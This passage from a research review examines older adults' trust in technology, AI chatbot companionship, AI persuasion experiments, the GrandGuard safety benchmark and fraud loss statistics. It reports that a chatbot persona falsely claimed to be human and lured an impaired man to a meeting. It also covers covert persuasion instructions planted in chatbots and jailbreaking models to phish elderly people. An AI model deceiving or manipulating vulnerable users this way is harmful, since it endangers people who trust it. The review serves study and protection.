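*Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging* (Risvy, Theodoratos and Pradhan, 2026), a review of 59 studies, found that many older people use a technology while refusing to depend on it, so it would be a mistake to conclude that older people trust technology too readily. One person who used a password manager kept a separate copy of the passwords and said, "the fact that I have a back-up says I don't trust it". Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine and then asks the pharmacist is doing much the same.

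Risvy and colleagues also found that trust tended to stay within a familiar brand or type of product, while distrust spread more easily from one technology to another. For example, people who had used Microsoft products at work were open to trusting Microsoft's other products at home. This makes it more plausible that people who trust an app will also trust an assistant the company adds later, although the reviewed studies did not test that.

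The way an AI tool describes itself can also mislead people. AARP found that 34 percent of people over 50 believed regulations would keep whatever they entered into an AI tool confidential if the tool described itself as compliant with HIPAA, an American health privacy law. AARP says this is incorrect and that most AI tools do not have to meet the privacy standards that apply to health care platforms.

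### Companionship

Few older people use chatbots for company. In Pew's 2026 data, 1 percent of Americans aged 65 and over do so, compared with 7 percent of those under 30. Older people's lower overall use of chatbots explains only part of this difference. Among chatbot users, the shares are roughly 4 percent of the older group (1 percent out of 23 percent) and 11 percent of the younger one (7 percent out of 66 percent). The older figure is rough because Pew rounds to whole numbers. One percent of the roughly 60 million Americans over 65 is about 600,000 people.

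A question about chatbots may also miss people who talk to a smart speaker. Wolfe's *Caregiving Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Older Adults and Their Preferences* reports on interviews with 28 people aged 65 to 84. One sometimes thought of Alexa as "my best friend", while others worried about coming to depend on technology.

Attachment is not harmful in itself. A widower may enjoy chatting to a smart speaker every evening. It is less clear whether such products relieve loneliness. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on chatbots, voice assistants and talking robots, some of which served as companions. The effects on health and well-being were mixed, and acceptance among older people was mostly low. Their objections included privacy, cost, stigma and a loss of independence.

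Most of the studies took place in richer countries and recruited mainly women and highly educated people, so they offer little evidence about lonely men who left school early. All the papers appeared before 2024, so few of the systems could converse as today's do. The smart speakers that Tang and colleagues tested were disappointing company because they lacked this ability. A system that can keep a conversation going might comfort users more and also make them more attached to it.

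Dropout can make a companion robot look more effective than it is. Suppose researchers give one to 60 lonely people. Forty keep it, and their loneliness falls by an average of 9 points on a questionnaire. The other 20 send it back and feel no different.

- counting only those who kept it: a fall of 9 points
- counting everyone: (40 × 9 + 20 × 0) / 60 = 6 points
- if those who sent it back ended up 3 points lonelier: (40 × 9 − 20 × 3) / 60 = 5 points

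Weekly visits from a researcher to check the robot also provide company, so a fair trial would give the comparison group the same visits. The evidence so far does not justify either prescribing a chatbot for loneliness or taking one away from somebody who enjoys it.

### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

AI systems can now argue more persuasively by text than people who do it for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged messages with an AI system or a human, without knowing which. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, professional canvassers moved people about 7 points towards the policy, elite debaters about 8 and AI about 13.

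In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. That restriction also cut checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false. So people who feel well informed after such a conversation have little reason to assume that what they learned was true.

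When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring about money, because people usually can't get a payment back after their opinion reverts.

The advantage may be smaller in speech. A 294-word reply would take about two minutes to read aloud at 150 words a minute, so a voice assistant could not deliver claims nearly as fast as a text chatbot. People who use AI by voice because they read poorly might be less exposed to this kind of persuasion. But speech may persuade in other ways, such as through rapport, and these experiments did not test speech.

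Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to discuss a set topic, while *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied chatbot use closer to daily life. The researchers built a chatbot and let 3,160 registered voters in three American states use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

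Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point with covert persuasion, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by about 21 points with the open conversation.

Part of the reason is that the topic seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the home page. The instruction increased the share of people who met the intended arguments by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people can be estimated by division:

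0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations.

The paper reports an effect of 0.068, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

Neither experiment shows that older or less educated people are easier to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 characteristics of their participants, and only prior agreement and knowledge of the issue reliably changed AI's lead over human persuaders. The lead was 7.0 points among those who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more. However, if older people were easier for both AI and humans to persuade, by the same amount, AI's lead would stay the same and this test would not detect their greater susceptibility.

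Velez and colleagues describe results for subgroups based on people's earlier use of AI and their trust in the platform. Covert persuasion moved people who trusted the platform somewhat more than those who did not, but the difference could be due to chance. Because these subgroups are not based on age, the claim that older people are especially easy for AI to persuade needs other evidence.

### When the product is designed to exploit

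The one check on a company with a hidden aim is that users may notice and leave. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who used the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. This check is weaker for users who are confused or attached to the product. Companies may also have many opportunities to pursue a hidden aim. A topic like basic income seldom comes up, but a companion product that aims to keep its user talking can pursue that aim in every conversation.

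In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on the best-known case involving an older person. A 76-year-old retired man in New Jersey, cognitively impaired after a stroke, had been exchanging romantic messages with a Meta chatbot persona on Facebook Messenger. The persona's messages assured him that it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. His family tried to stop him, but he set out, fell on the way to the train and died of his injuries. Scammers also use romantic personas to get money, but this one belonged to Meta, which runs Messenger.

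*GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the death as a sign of the risk from start-ups that market AI companions. But the persona came from Meta, an established company, and was available in an ordinary messaging app, so the man did not need to seek out a specialist companion product.

This case shows that a chatbot's messages can lead a cognitively impaired person to take a physical risk, and that the person's family may be unable to prevent it even if they know. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people with similar impairments talk to such personas without coming to harm. It also doesn't prove that Meta set out to exploit the man, since a chatbot could send the same messages if the company rewarded engagement and failed to think about confused users.

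The case suggests a remedy that does not depend on identifying vulnerable users. If a company prevented its personas from claiming to be human or proposing a meeting, it would interrupt this sequence of events at two points. Some laws go further and ban the exploitation of vulnerability itself.

### GrandGuard and the risks of older people's chatbot use

Fan and colleagues built GrandGuard to measure how well chatbots handle such risks. They derived 50 types of risk from 25 reported incidents, 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum about elder care and six earlier studies. The risks fall into five areas: mental well-being, money, medicine, privacy and "toxicity", which includes manipulation and ageism. They kept a risk only if the same exchange would be considerably safer for a typical younger adult. One example is a user asking how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark.

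Three researchers wrote 500 risky prompts, a language model generated 10,000 more, and GPT-5.1 helped filter these down to 3,249. The researchers then gave 500 of the prompts to ten models. A response counted as safe only if it acknowledged the age-related risk and avoided helping with anything dangerous. The table shows six of the models, most of which have newer successors.

| Model | Safe | Failed one test | Failed both | Safe with GrandGuard's help |
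|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 7.2% | 3.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.2% | 30.2% | 13.6% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 39.6% | 15.4% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.6% | 43.2% | 17.2% | 91.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.2% | 54.0% | 17.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.6% | 49.2% | 28.2% | 72.0% |

Seven of the ten models gave unsafe responses more than half the time, but most of these responses failed only one of the two tests. Safe advice that didn't mention the user's age would count as unsafe, and a retired electrician of 70 might well prefer it. The share that failed both tests, between 3 and 28 percent, is a better guide to serious failures, though it misses answers that mention the danger and then help anyway.

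When Fan and colleagues asked the models directly whether the prompts were risky, Gemini flagged 95 percent of them, although only 45 percent of its own responses were safe. They interpret this as a gap between models' knowledge and their behavior. They may be right, but the prompts were risky by design, so a model that flagged every prompt would have scored 100 percent.

The last column of the table shows the results when a second model checked each prompt for risks and gave the chatbot hidden safety instructions. Most models scored much higher, probably in part because the second model instructed the chatbot to acknowledge the risk, which is half of what the scoring rewards.

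Fan and colleagues also retrained Llama Guard 3, a model that screens prompts, which raised the share of risky prompts it caught from 36 to 96 percent. They tested it on the same kind of material they had trained it on, so it would probably do less well with real users. When they left harmless synthetic examples out of the training, only about half of its alarms were correct, and so many false alarms could easily annoy the people it is supposed to protect.

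The prompts only partly resemble real use. Each one has to reveal or hint that the user is old, whereas a real person asking about a light fitting seldom mentions their age. The prompts are also single messages, while the man in New Jersey became attached over a longer exchange. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that machine-written prompts may differ in style from real ones, and that people who use voice assistants or rely on carers may face other risks.

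Fan and colleagues' comparison of age groups also raises a question of dignity. It describes sexual situations as "consensual discussion" for younger adults but as a risk of coercion or exploitation for older ones, although many couples in their seventies have consensual sex. Fan and colleagues do warn against assuming that older people are incapable, and they advise developers to treat age as one cue among several. A benchmark would be more convincing if its developers used long conversations that older people had agreed to share, and asked older people which warnings they wanted.

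## What fraud records and experiments show about age

In the United States, people over 60 are less likely than younger adults to report losing money to fraud, but those who do lose money tend to lose more. Arguments about whether older people are easy to deceive often cite only one of these facts. Following a fraud from the first contact to the last payment helps show where age makes a difference.

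### From a contact to a loss

The amount a person can expect to lose to fraud in a year is

expected loss = contacts × chance of engaging × chance of paying × amount paid.

Contacts are the fraudulent calls, messages and advertisements that reach a person. Engaging means responding to one, for example by calling the number it gives. The chance of paying is the chance that someone who has engaged then pays, and the amount is everything the victim hands over before the fraud ends. The first three together determine the loss rate, and the amount is the loss size.

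A case from December 2024 shows the steps. An older American saw a computer pop-up with a number for the "Microsoft Help Desk" (the contact), called it (engaging), was told that criminals had got into the bank account, and wired $49,500 (paying, and the amount). The victim reported it quickly, and the receiving bank froze the full amount.

With invented figures, an older person can be half as likely to lose money as a younger one and still have twice the expected loss:

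| | Contacts a year | Chance of engaging | Chance of paying | Amount | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 | 100 | 2% | 5% | $1,000 | $100 |
| Aged 75 | 100 | 1% | 5% | $4,000 | $200 |

People who say that age makes someone vulnerable to fraud usually mean that it raises the chance of engaging with a scammer or paying one. Age could also affect how many scam attempts reach a person and how much that person loses. A retired man at home all day may answer more calls, and a woman who has saved for forty years has more to lose. Official records also depend on a fifth factor, the chance that a victim reports the fraud, which nobody knows well for any age group.

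### Fewer losses, but larger ones

The most detailed American figures by age come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, which runs a database of complaints from the public, other agencies and companies. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) covers complaints made in 2024. The agency sent Congress the next edition on 19 October 2026. Rijo's *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (2026) and Almazora's *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* (2026) give its main figures for 2025.

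| Fraud reports from people aged 60 and over | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All fraud reports | 421,031 | 469,597 |
| Reports of a loss | 109,580 | about 123,000 |
| Share of reports with no loss | 74% | 74% |
| Total reported losses | $2.4 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Median loss | $900 | about $900 |
| Median loss at 80 and over | $1,650 | $2,000 |
| Losses above $100,000, as a share of loss reports | 5% | 6% |
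| Losses above $100,000, as a share of the money | 68% | 70% |

In 2024 the median loss was $900, meaning about half of victims lost less and half lost more, while the average was about $21,900 ($2.4 billion divided by 109,580 reports). The average is so much higher because 5,125 older Americans reported losing more than $100,000 that year, about $320,000 each. Neither the median nor the average describes a typical victim of the frauds that cause most of the losses. A warning about $900 losses would not cover most of the money lost, and one about $320,000 losses would not apply to most victims.

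Large losses also explain most of the growth. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of older people's reports rose by 39 percent for losses under $10,000, by 183 percent for losses between $10,000 and $100,000, and by 351 percent for losses above $100,000. The total amount lost rose about fourfold, because the number of loss reports rose by 59 percent and the average loss grew to about 2.5 times its 2020 level.

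Whatever drove this growth after 2020 seems to have affected people of all ages, not only older people. Older people's reported losses rose fivefold, or by 400 percent, between 2020 and 2025. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to a congressional committee, puts the increase for all ages at nearly 430 percent over the same period and attributes it largely to the same surge in losses of $100,000 or more.

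After adjusting for population, the FTC found that people over 60 were 14 percent less likely than those aged 18 to 59 to report losing money in 2025, but more than twice as likely to report losing over $100,000. About 30 percent of American adults are 60 or over, and in 2024 they accounted for 42 percent of the reported losses for which the FTC knew the victim's age. Per person, they lost about 1.7 times as much as younger adults (0.42/0.30 divided by 0.58/0.70). If they were also 14 percent less likely to report a loss that year, the average older victim lost roughly twice as much as the average younger one.

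### Do older people really lose money less often?

Older people file far more reports than younger adults about frauds in which they lost no money, most often calls from someone claiming to represent Medicare, Amazon or a bank. The FTC suggests that they may be better at avoiding a loss, more inclined to report a fraud that failed, or both. If they are more inclined to report failed frauds, the 74 percent figure would overstate how well they avoid losses.

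The lower rate of reported losses is stronger evidence, but differences in reporting could produce a gap as small as 14 percent. If older and younger people were equally likely to lose money, but 5 percent of younger victims and 4.3 percent of older victims reported their loss, the records would show a rate 14 percent lower for older people. No survey is precise enough to rule out such a small difference in reporting.

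The economists Grosz and Raval studied what happened when the FTC made its reporting website easier to use. Reports rose substantially, and those from older adults rose most. This may mean that the old form had put off older victims in particular. The FTC points out that older people may instead have been reporting all along but leaving out their age, which is optional on the form and included in fewer than half of fraud reports.

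So the records do not establish that older people lose money less often, but they make it hard to believe that they do so much more often, because older victims would then have to report their losses far less often than younger ones. If older people were twice as likely to lose money, for example, older victims would have to report at only 43 percent of the younger rate (0.86 / 2).

### Different frauds at different ages

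The gap between older and younger adults varies widely by type of fraud. In 2024, after adjusting for population, older adults were five times as likely as younger ones to report losing money to a technical support scam. They were nearly three times as likely to report losing money over a fake prize or lottery, and somewhat less than one and a half times as likely to report losing it to a romance scam or to someone posing as a government official. They were less likely to report losses from online shopping, and much less likely to report losses from investment and job scams.

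Much of this follows from how people live. Retired people seldom look for work, so job scams seldom appeal to them. Even so, older adults' losses to these scams nearly quadrupled in 2024 as fraudsters began offering payment for simple online tasks. People who buy less online have fewer chances to pay for a parcel that never arrives. Someone who first used a computer at 55 may also be more likely to believe a false virus warning than someone who grew up dismissing them. If that explains the gap in technical support scams, the gap should shrink as people with long experience of computers reach old age. The multiple fell from 5 in 2024 to a little over 4 in 2025, but one year's change is weak evidence of a trend.

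In 2024, older people were much less likely than younger adults to report losing money to investment scams, but they lost more to these scams than to any other type. In 2025, investment scams cost them $1.06 billion, over a third of all their reported losses. Investment scams rank first by the amount older people lost, although technical support scams rank first by their risk relative to younger adults.

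The size of such a loss depends a good deal on how the fraud works. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes the usual course of an investment scam that uses cryptocurrency:

1. The offender makes contact by text message, social media, an advertisement or a dating app, and moves the conversation to a messaging service.
2. The victim joins what looks like a group of knowledgeable investors and sends some money to a fake trading platform.
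3. The platform displays invented profits, and the offenders encourage larger payments and even offer loans.
4. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the offenders demand taxes and fees, and then disappear.
5. Somebody offers to recover the money, for a further payment.

Each payment makes the next one easier to justify, and the fraud can continue as long as the victim has money. Scammers posing as banks or officials can also take very large sums. They tell people their savings are in danger and must be moved. According to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026), they often coach victims on what to tell bank staff and warn them not to talk to friends or family. In one version, couriers collect cash or gold at the victim's door. The FBI received only about 725 complaints of this kind in 2025, but the average loss was $430,000.

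### The losses nobody reports

Since most victims never complain to an agency, the FTC also estimates older people's total losses, which it put at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion for 2024. The range is so wide almost entirely because of one assumption.

The high estimate uses two reporting rates from a study by Raval. He took nine FTC court cases in which company records named the affected customers, and checked how many of those customers appeared in the complaints database. In cases where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0 percent had complained. In cases where it was higher, 6.7 percent had. To apply these rates, the FTC divides reported losses by the share that it assumes people report. For victims of all ages in 2024:

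- losses under $1,000: $154 million / 0.020 = $7.7 billion
- losses of $1,000 or more: $12.6 billion / 0.067 = $188 billion
- total: about $196 billion

Older people account for $81.5 billion of that total. To estimate the missing ages, the FTC assumed that people who left out their age were no older or younger than people who lost similar amounts and did give their age.

The low estimate keeps both rates for losses under $10,000 but assumes that every loss of $10,000 or more is already in the database. The two estimates therefore differ only in how they treat large losses. If H stands for the large losses that older people reported, in billions of dollars, then

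H / 0.067 − H = 81.5 − 10.1, so H ≈ 5.1.

This is more than the $2.4 billion in the table because the estimate adds some complaints made to the FBI and divides losses from reports that gave no age among the age groups. All other losses, after correction, come to about $5 billion. The estimate for older people, in billions of dollars, is then 5 + 5.1/q, where q is the share of large losses that reaches the database.

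| Share of large losses reported (q) | Estimated losses of people 60 and over, 2024 |
|---|---|
| 6.7% | $81.5 billion |
| 25% | about $25 billion |
| 50% | about $15 billion |
| 100% | $10.1 billion |

Halving the 2.0 percent rate would add only $7.7 billion to the $196 billion total for all ages. The total depends mainly on how many people report losing $10,000 or more. Raval's nine cases contain no information about that, because the average loss was below $10,000 in every case. The same limitation applies to a survey that the FTC often cites, in which 4.8 percent of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private organisation that handles consumer complaints). In the survey's 2017 round, half of the victims who lost money had lost $100 or less.

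Neither end of the range is very plausible. Someone who lost $200,000 has much more reason to complain than someone who lost $40, but some victims are too ashamed to tell anyone, do not know where to report, or never realise what happened. When AARP and NORC estimated losses to relatives and strangers, they assumed that about two-thirds of people exploited by strangers report it to the authorities. If two-thirds of large losses also reached the FTC's database, the table's formula would give about $13 billion. However, a report to the local police may never reach that database, so the true share could be much lower.

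The FTC's range for 2025 is $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion. The upper figure rose by 47 percent in a year, but it is calculated by dividing reported losses by 0.067, which multiplies every reported dollar by about 15. It would therefore rise if victims of large frauds became more willing to report them, even if fraud had not increased. The FTC says, "The scale of underreporting, particularly when losses are high, is not well understood" (quoted in Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*).

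### What the FBI's figures add

The FBI separately collects complaints about internet crime. In 2025 it received 201,266 from people aged 60 and over, who reported losing $7.7 billion, including $352 million in complaints that mentioned AI. The $7.7 billion is more than twice the losses older people reported to the FTC, but the two totals cannot be added together because some victims complain to both agencies.

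Losses reported to the FBI by people over 60 rose 59 percent from 2024 to 2025, from about $4.9 billion to $7.7 billion. AARP's *New FBI Report* correctly gives "about a 60 percent increase", but HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives 37 percent, which is the increase in their complaints, from about 147,000 to 201,266. People over 60 also accounted for about 37 percent of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025, as CyberScoop notes, and this may have contributed to HSToday's error.

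The FBI and FTC figures differ on whether losses are rising faster among older people. In the FBI's data, losses rose by 26 percent across all ages and by more than twice that among people over 60. In the FTC's data, both groups' losses rose by about a quarter. The difference may be because more older victims reported to the FBI, or because more of them gave their age. More than a fifth of the FBI's complaints omit age, so a change in how many people include it could noticeably move the figures.

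The breakdown by age is more useful than the trend. The table shows each age group's average loss per complaint, first for all internet crime and then for sextortion, in which the offender threatens to publish intimate pictures unless the victim pays.

| Age | Complaints, all crimes | Average loss, all crimes | Average loss, sextortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $5,000 | $330 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $11,100 | $680 |
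| 40–49 | 167,066 | $17,700 | $840 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $29,600 | $1,200 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $38,500 | $2,430 |

These averages include people who complained but paid nothing, so they reflect both the chance of paying and the amount paid. Both columns rise with every age group from the twenties onwards. The average loss for all crimes together does not jump suddenly at 60, but the average sextortion loss doubles there, as it does between the twenties and the thirties. The sextortion column compares people facing the same kind of threat, so its rise suggests that more expensive types of fraud explain only part of older people's higher losses.

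### Wealth, targeting or ageing

One view is that ageing itself makes people easier to deceive, because memory and judgement decline or because older people are lonelier or more trusting. Knowable Magazine's *When scammers target seniors* (2026) describes scams as using particular persuasive tactics to exploit older people's vulnerabilities. The rival view is that most older people are no easier to fool than anyone else, and that older people's losses are large because they have more money, offenders target it, and a minority with cognitive impairment lose a great deal.

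Wealth explains the FBI's average losses better than cognitive decline does. Few people in their fifties have dementia, yet they lose nearly six times as much per complaint as people in their twenties. They do have savings and access to credit. Novak also links the FTC's figures to wealth, noting that baby boomers, now between 62 and 80, hold about 51 percent of American wealth, compared with 11 percent for millennials. An offender who asks for everything in the account will get more from a wealthy retiree than from a young adult with little saved, even if both believe the story equally.

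Wealth is a weaker explanation for the larger losses reported after 80, because many people of that age have been spending their savings for years. Their median reported loss in 2025 was $2,000, more than twice the figure for everyone over 60. Part of the difference comes from who files the report. In 2024, somebody else, such as a son or daughter, filed about 16 percent of the reports for people over 80, compared with less than 4 percent for people in their sixties. When somebody else filed, the median loss for people 80 and over was $6,000. The database does not record why families step in. They may do so mainly when a loss is large, which would raise the median, or because the victim can no longer manage, which would support the view that decline matters.

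The way offenders contact people could also explain some of this. People over 80 lose money mostly to frauds that begin with a phone call, and phone frauds cause large losses at every age. A caller can keep the victim talking and respond to each doubt as it comes up.

A low loss rate for older people as a group is also compatible with very high risk for some of them. Take 1,000 younger adults, of whom 20 lose money in a year, and 1,000 older adults in two groups (the figures are again invented):

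| Older adults | Number | Loss rate | Victims | Average loss | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without impairment | 900 | 1% | 9 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| With cognitive impairment | 100 | 8% | 8 | $50,000 | $400,000 |

In this example, the older group has 17 victims, 15 percent fewer than the younger group, which is close to the gap in the real data. Nine out of ten older people are half as likely as a younger adult to lose money, so it would be wrong to call older people in general vulnerable. But the impaired tenth account for nine of every ten dollars the older group loses, so the group's lower average doesn't mean there is no problem.

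Relabeling the second row "wealthy and heavily targeted" would not change the totals. The real records would look alike in both cases, because complaint forms have no questions about memory or savings. Six percent of the loss reports account for 70 percent of the money, which shows that a small group suffers most of the losses but not what those people have in common.

Loneliness is even harder to judge from complaints. Older adults were 48 percent more likely than younger ones to report losing money to a romance scam in 2025, which would be consistent with widowed people looking for company. But lonely people of any age may answer a stranger's message, and romance scams accounted for only $384 million of older adults' reported losses, about an eighth of the total. Loneliness could also leave people with nobody to consult, which would raise their chance of paying in every type of fraud. A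 breakdown by fraud type would not reveal that effect.

Experiments can separate some of these causes better than complaint records can. Researchers can test the memory of people of all ages, ask about their savings and social life, and then send them all the same harmless imitation of a scam. Everyone is contacted the same number of times, and the results do not depend on who is willing to complain. If older people with good memories responded no more often than younger people, the case that age itself is not the cause would be much stronger.

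Such a test covers only the start of a fraud, but victims lose most of the money in later payments. No ethics committee would let researchers test whether a volunteer would go on to send $300,000. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues do not make up for this limit, because they did not establish whether older people are easier to persuade.

The evidence so far fits the second view better for people in their sixties and seventies. They report losing money no more often than younger adults do. The amounts they lose are larger, but losses rise with age from early adulthood. They also lose money more often to some frauds and less often to others, which is hard to explain by a general weakness. The case for decline is stronger past 80, though the records allow other explanations. Treating every customer over 60 as impaired would insult most of them, but a bank that ignored age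 altogether might overlook the oldest, who typically lose the most.

### Does going online raise the risk?

The growth of fraud on social media is the most worrying trend in these records for someone deciding whether to go online late in life. Older Americans reported losing $750 million in 2025 to frauds that first reached them on social media. That was about 12 times as much as in 2020 and more than they reported losing through any other kind of contact. Investment scams accounted for 56 percent of these losses and romance scams for 23 percent.

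The median individual loss, however, was smaller when the fraud began on social media ($599) than when it began with a phone call ($3,000). In 2024, close to a third of older people's loss reports from social media concerned online shopping, where people usually lose the price of whatever they tried to buy. Social media fraud therefore causes many small losses and a few very large ones. For people over 80, the phone was still by far the most common and most costly route in 2024, so staying offline would not have protected them from the fraud they were most likely to lose money to.

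None of this measures how much a person's risk changes when they go online. The twelvefold growth might come from more older people using social media, more offenders working there, or offenders moving there from the telephone. If offenders mostly moved from the telephone, total contacts would have risen much less than the social media figure suggests.

Comparing people who use the internet with people who don't is also misleading. Those who go online late in life are probably healthier and better off than those who never do. Good health should make them harder to deceive, but having more money makes each loss larger, so the comparison could be biased in either direction.

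A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, avoids much of this. Suppose that among 1,000 older people who started using the internet, 20 lost money to fraud in the year before and 35 in the year after. Among 1,000 similar people who stayed offline, the number rose from 20 to 28 over the same period. Fraud was becoming more common for everyone, so the best estimate of the effect of going online is (35 − 20) − (28 − 20) = 7 extra victims per 1,000, less than half the 15 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

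Even this estimate assumes that nothing else changed for the people who went online. A woman may open her first Facebook account because her husband has died, in the same year that she becomes lonelier and takes charge of the savings. A good panel study would need to record the bereavement as well as the account. It should also record how much people lost, since 7 extra victims of a $40 shopping fraud would otherwise count the same as 7 extra victims of a fake trading platform.

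## How AI changes fraud for people who use it and people who do not

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire got a telephone call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the coming primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a magician was paid $150 to make the copy and used a service that sells voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. Anyone with a telephone could receive such a call, whether or not they had ever used AI.

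Fraud for money can reach people in the same way. An offender who wants to sound like a woman's grandson needs recordings of the grandson, who may have posted hours of video. The only thing the offender needs to know about the woman is her telephone number. Her exposure therefore depends partly on what her relatives put online.

AI could raise a person's expected loss from fraud by increasing how often scammers contact them, how likely they are to engage, how likely they are to pay, or how much they pay. The evidence is strongest for an effect on engagement and weakest for an effect on the amount paid.

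### Cheaper contacts and better messages

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them victims of trafficking. The compounds ran romance-baiting scams, in which the offender spends weeks winning a target's affection and then steers them to a fake investment platform. In one division of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff worked only on making first contact and building trust, nearly always by text message. To save labour, they dropped targets who had little money or seldom replied.

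Having little money has therefore been some protection, and cheap AI could remove it. As an invented example, if weeks of conversation cost an offender $200 in labour per target and one target in 50 pays, the offender profits only if each victim hands over more than $10,000 (200 × 50). If AI cuts the cost to $2, the threshold falls to $100, and people with small savings become worth pursuing.

When Gressel and colleagues did their interviews, which ended in 2025, AI had not yet taken over scam conversations. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than a paid AI service, though Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices to change that. But all 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards described using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, draft replies and translate into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese. Speaking a language that few offenders can write therefore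 protects people less than it did. Speakers of languages that AI handles badly, such as Fulani, are probably still harder to reach, for the same reason that voice assistants serve them poorly.

AI has also become better at getting people to click on phishing emails, which imitate a trustworthy sender. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested such emails on 112 people. Between 30 and 44 percent clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69 to 79 percent for emails that people had designed using an expert set of rules. In a similar test on 101 people, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reported that 54 percent clicked on emails that AI had personalised and written without human help. Emails by human experts got the same rate, and control emails got 12 percent.

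Since the experts did equally well, the advantage over the control emails probably comes from tailoring a message to a particular person, which skilled offenders could always do. AI makes it affordable to do this for thousands of people.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), a study conducted with Reuters, found that 12 of 108 older volunteers (11 percent) clicked on a phishing email written by AI. The test had no younger group and no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot show whether age or the use of AI affected how many people clicked.

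Fluent AI writing also removes the spelling mistakes that people learned to look for as a sign of fraud. Spotting those mistakes mostly protected confident readers, so people with low literacy had less protection to lose.

### A week with an AI friend

Whether someone pays depends heavily on trust, and Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could build it. They told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. For a week, each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with a person and an AI system posing as a person, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Both followed an agenda based on scammers' manuals but kept the conversation to friendship. On the seventh day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

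The volunteers trusted the AI partner more than the human one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The difference was clear for emotional trust and felt connection, but too small to be sure of for reliability. They sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI, and one called its companionship "almost addictive". When asked to install an app, 46 percent did so for the AI partner and 18 percent for the human.

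The evidence on trust is stronger than the evidence on the app. With 22 volunteers, those percentages mean that about ten people did what the AI asked and about four did what the human asked. By the usual test for paired answers, that difference is statistically reliable only if all four who did what the human asked also did what the AI asked. The partners also recommended different apps, and some volunteers may have had more use for the AI's productivity tool than for the human's puzzle game.

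The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, so practised scammers might have done better. But the AI partner ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models. There were too few volunteers to compare age groups, and most were graduates. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

There is little evidence that AI raises the amount people lose once they start paying. Insiders consistently told Gressel and colleagues that senior staff took over then, because managers thought this stage too important to leave to software. AI may still help keep a victim paying. By late 2024, scam compounds routinely used face-swapping software on short video calls, which can reassure a victim who has begun to doubt that the person they are writing to is real.

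### The FBI's first count

The FBI first published a separate count of complaints involving AI in its figures for 2025. Those complaints accounted for a little over 4 percent of all reported losses.

| FBI complaints, 2025 | All ages | 60 and over | Older people's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | 3,143 | 14% |
| Losses in those complaints | $893 million | $352 million | 39% |
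| Average loss in those complaints | $39,900 | $112,200 | |
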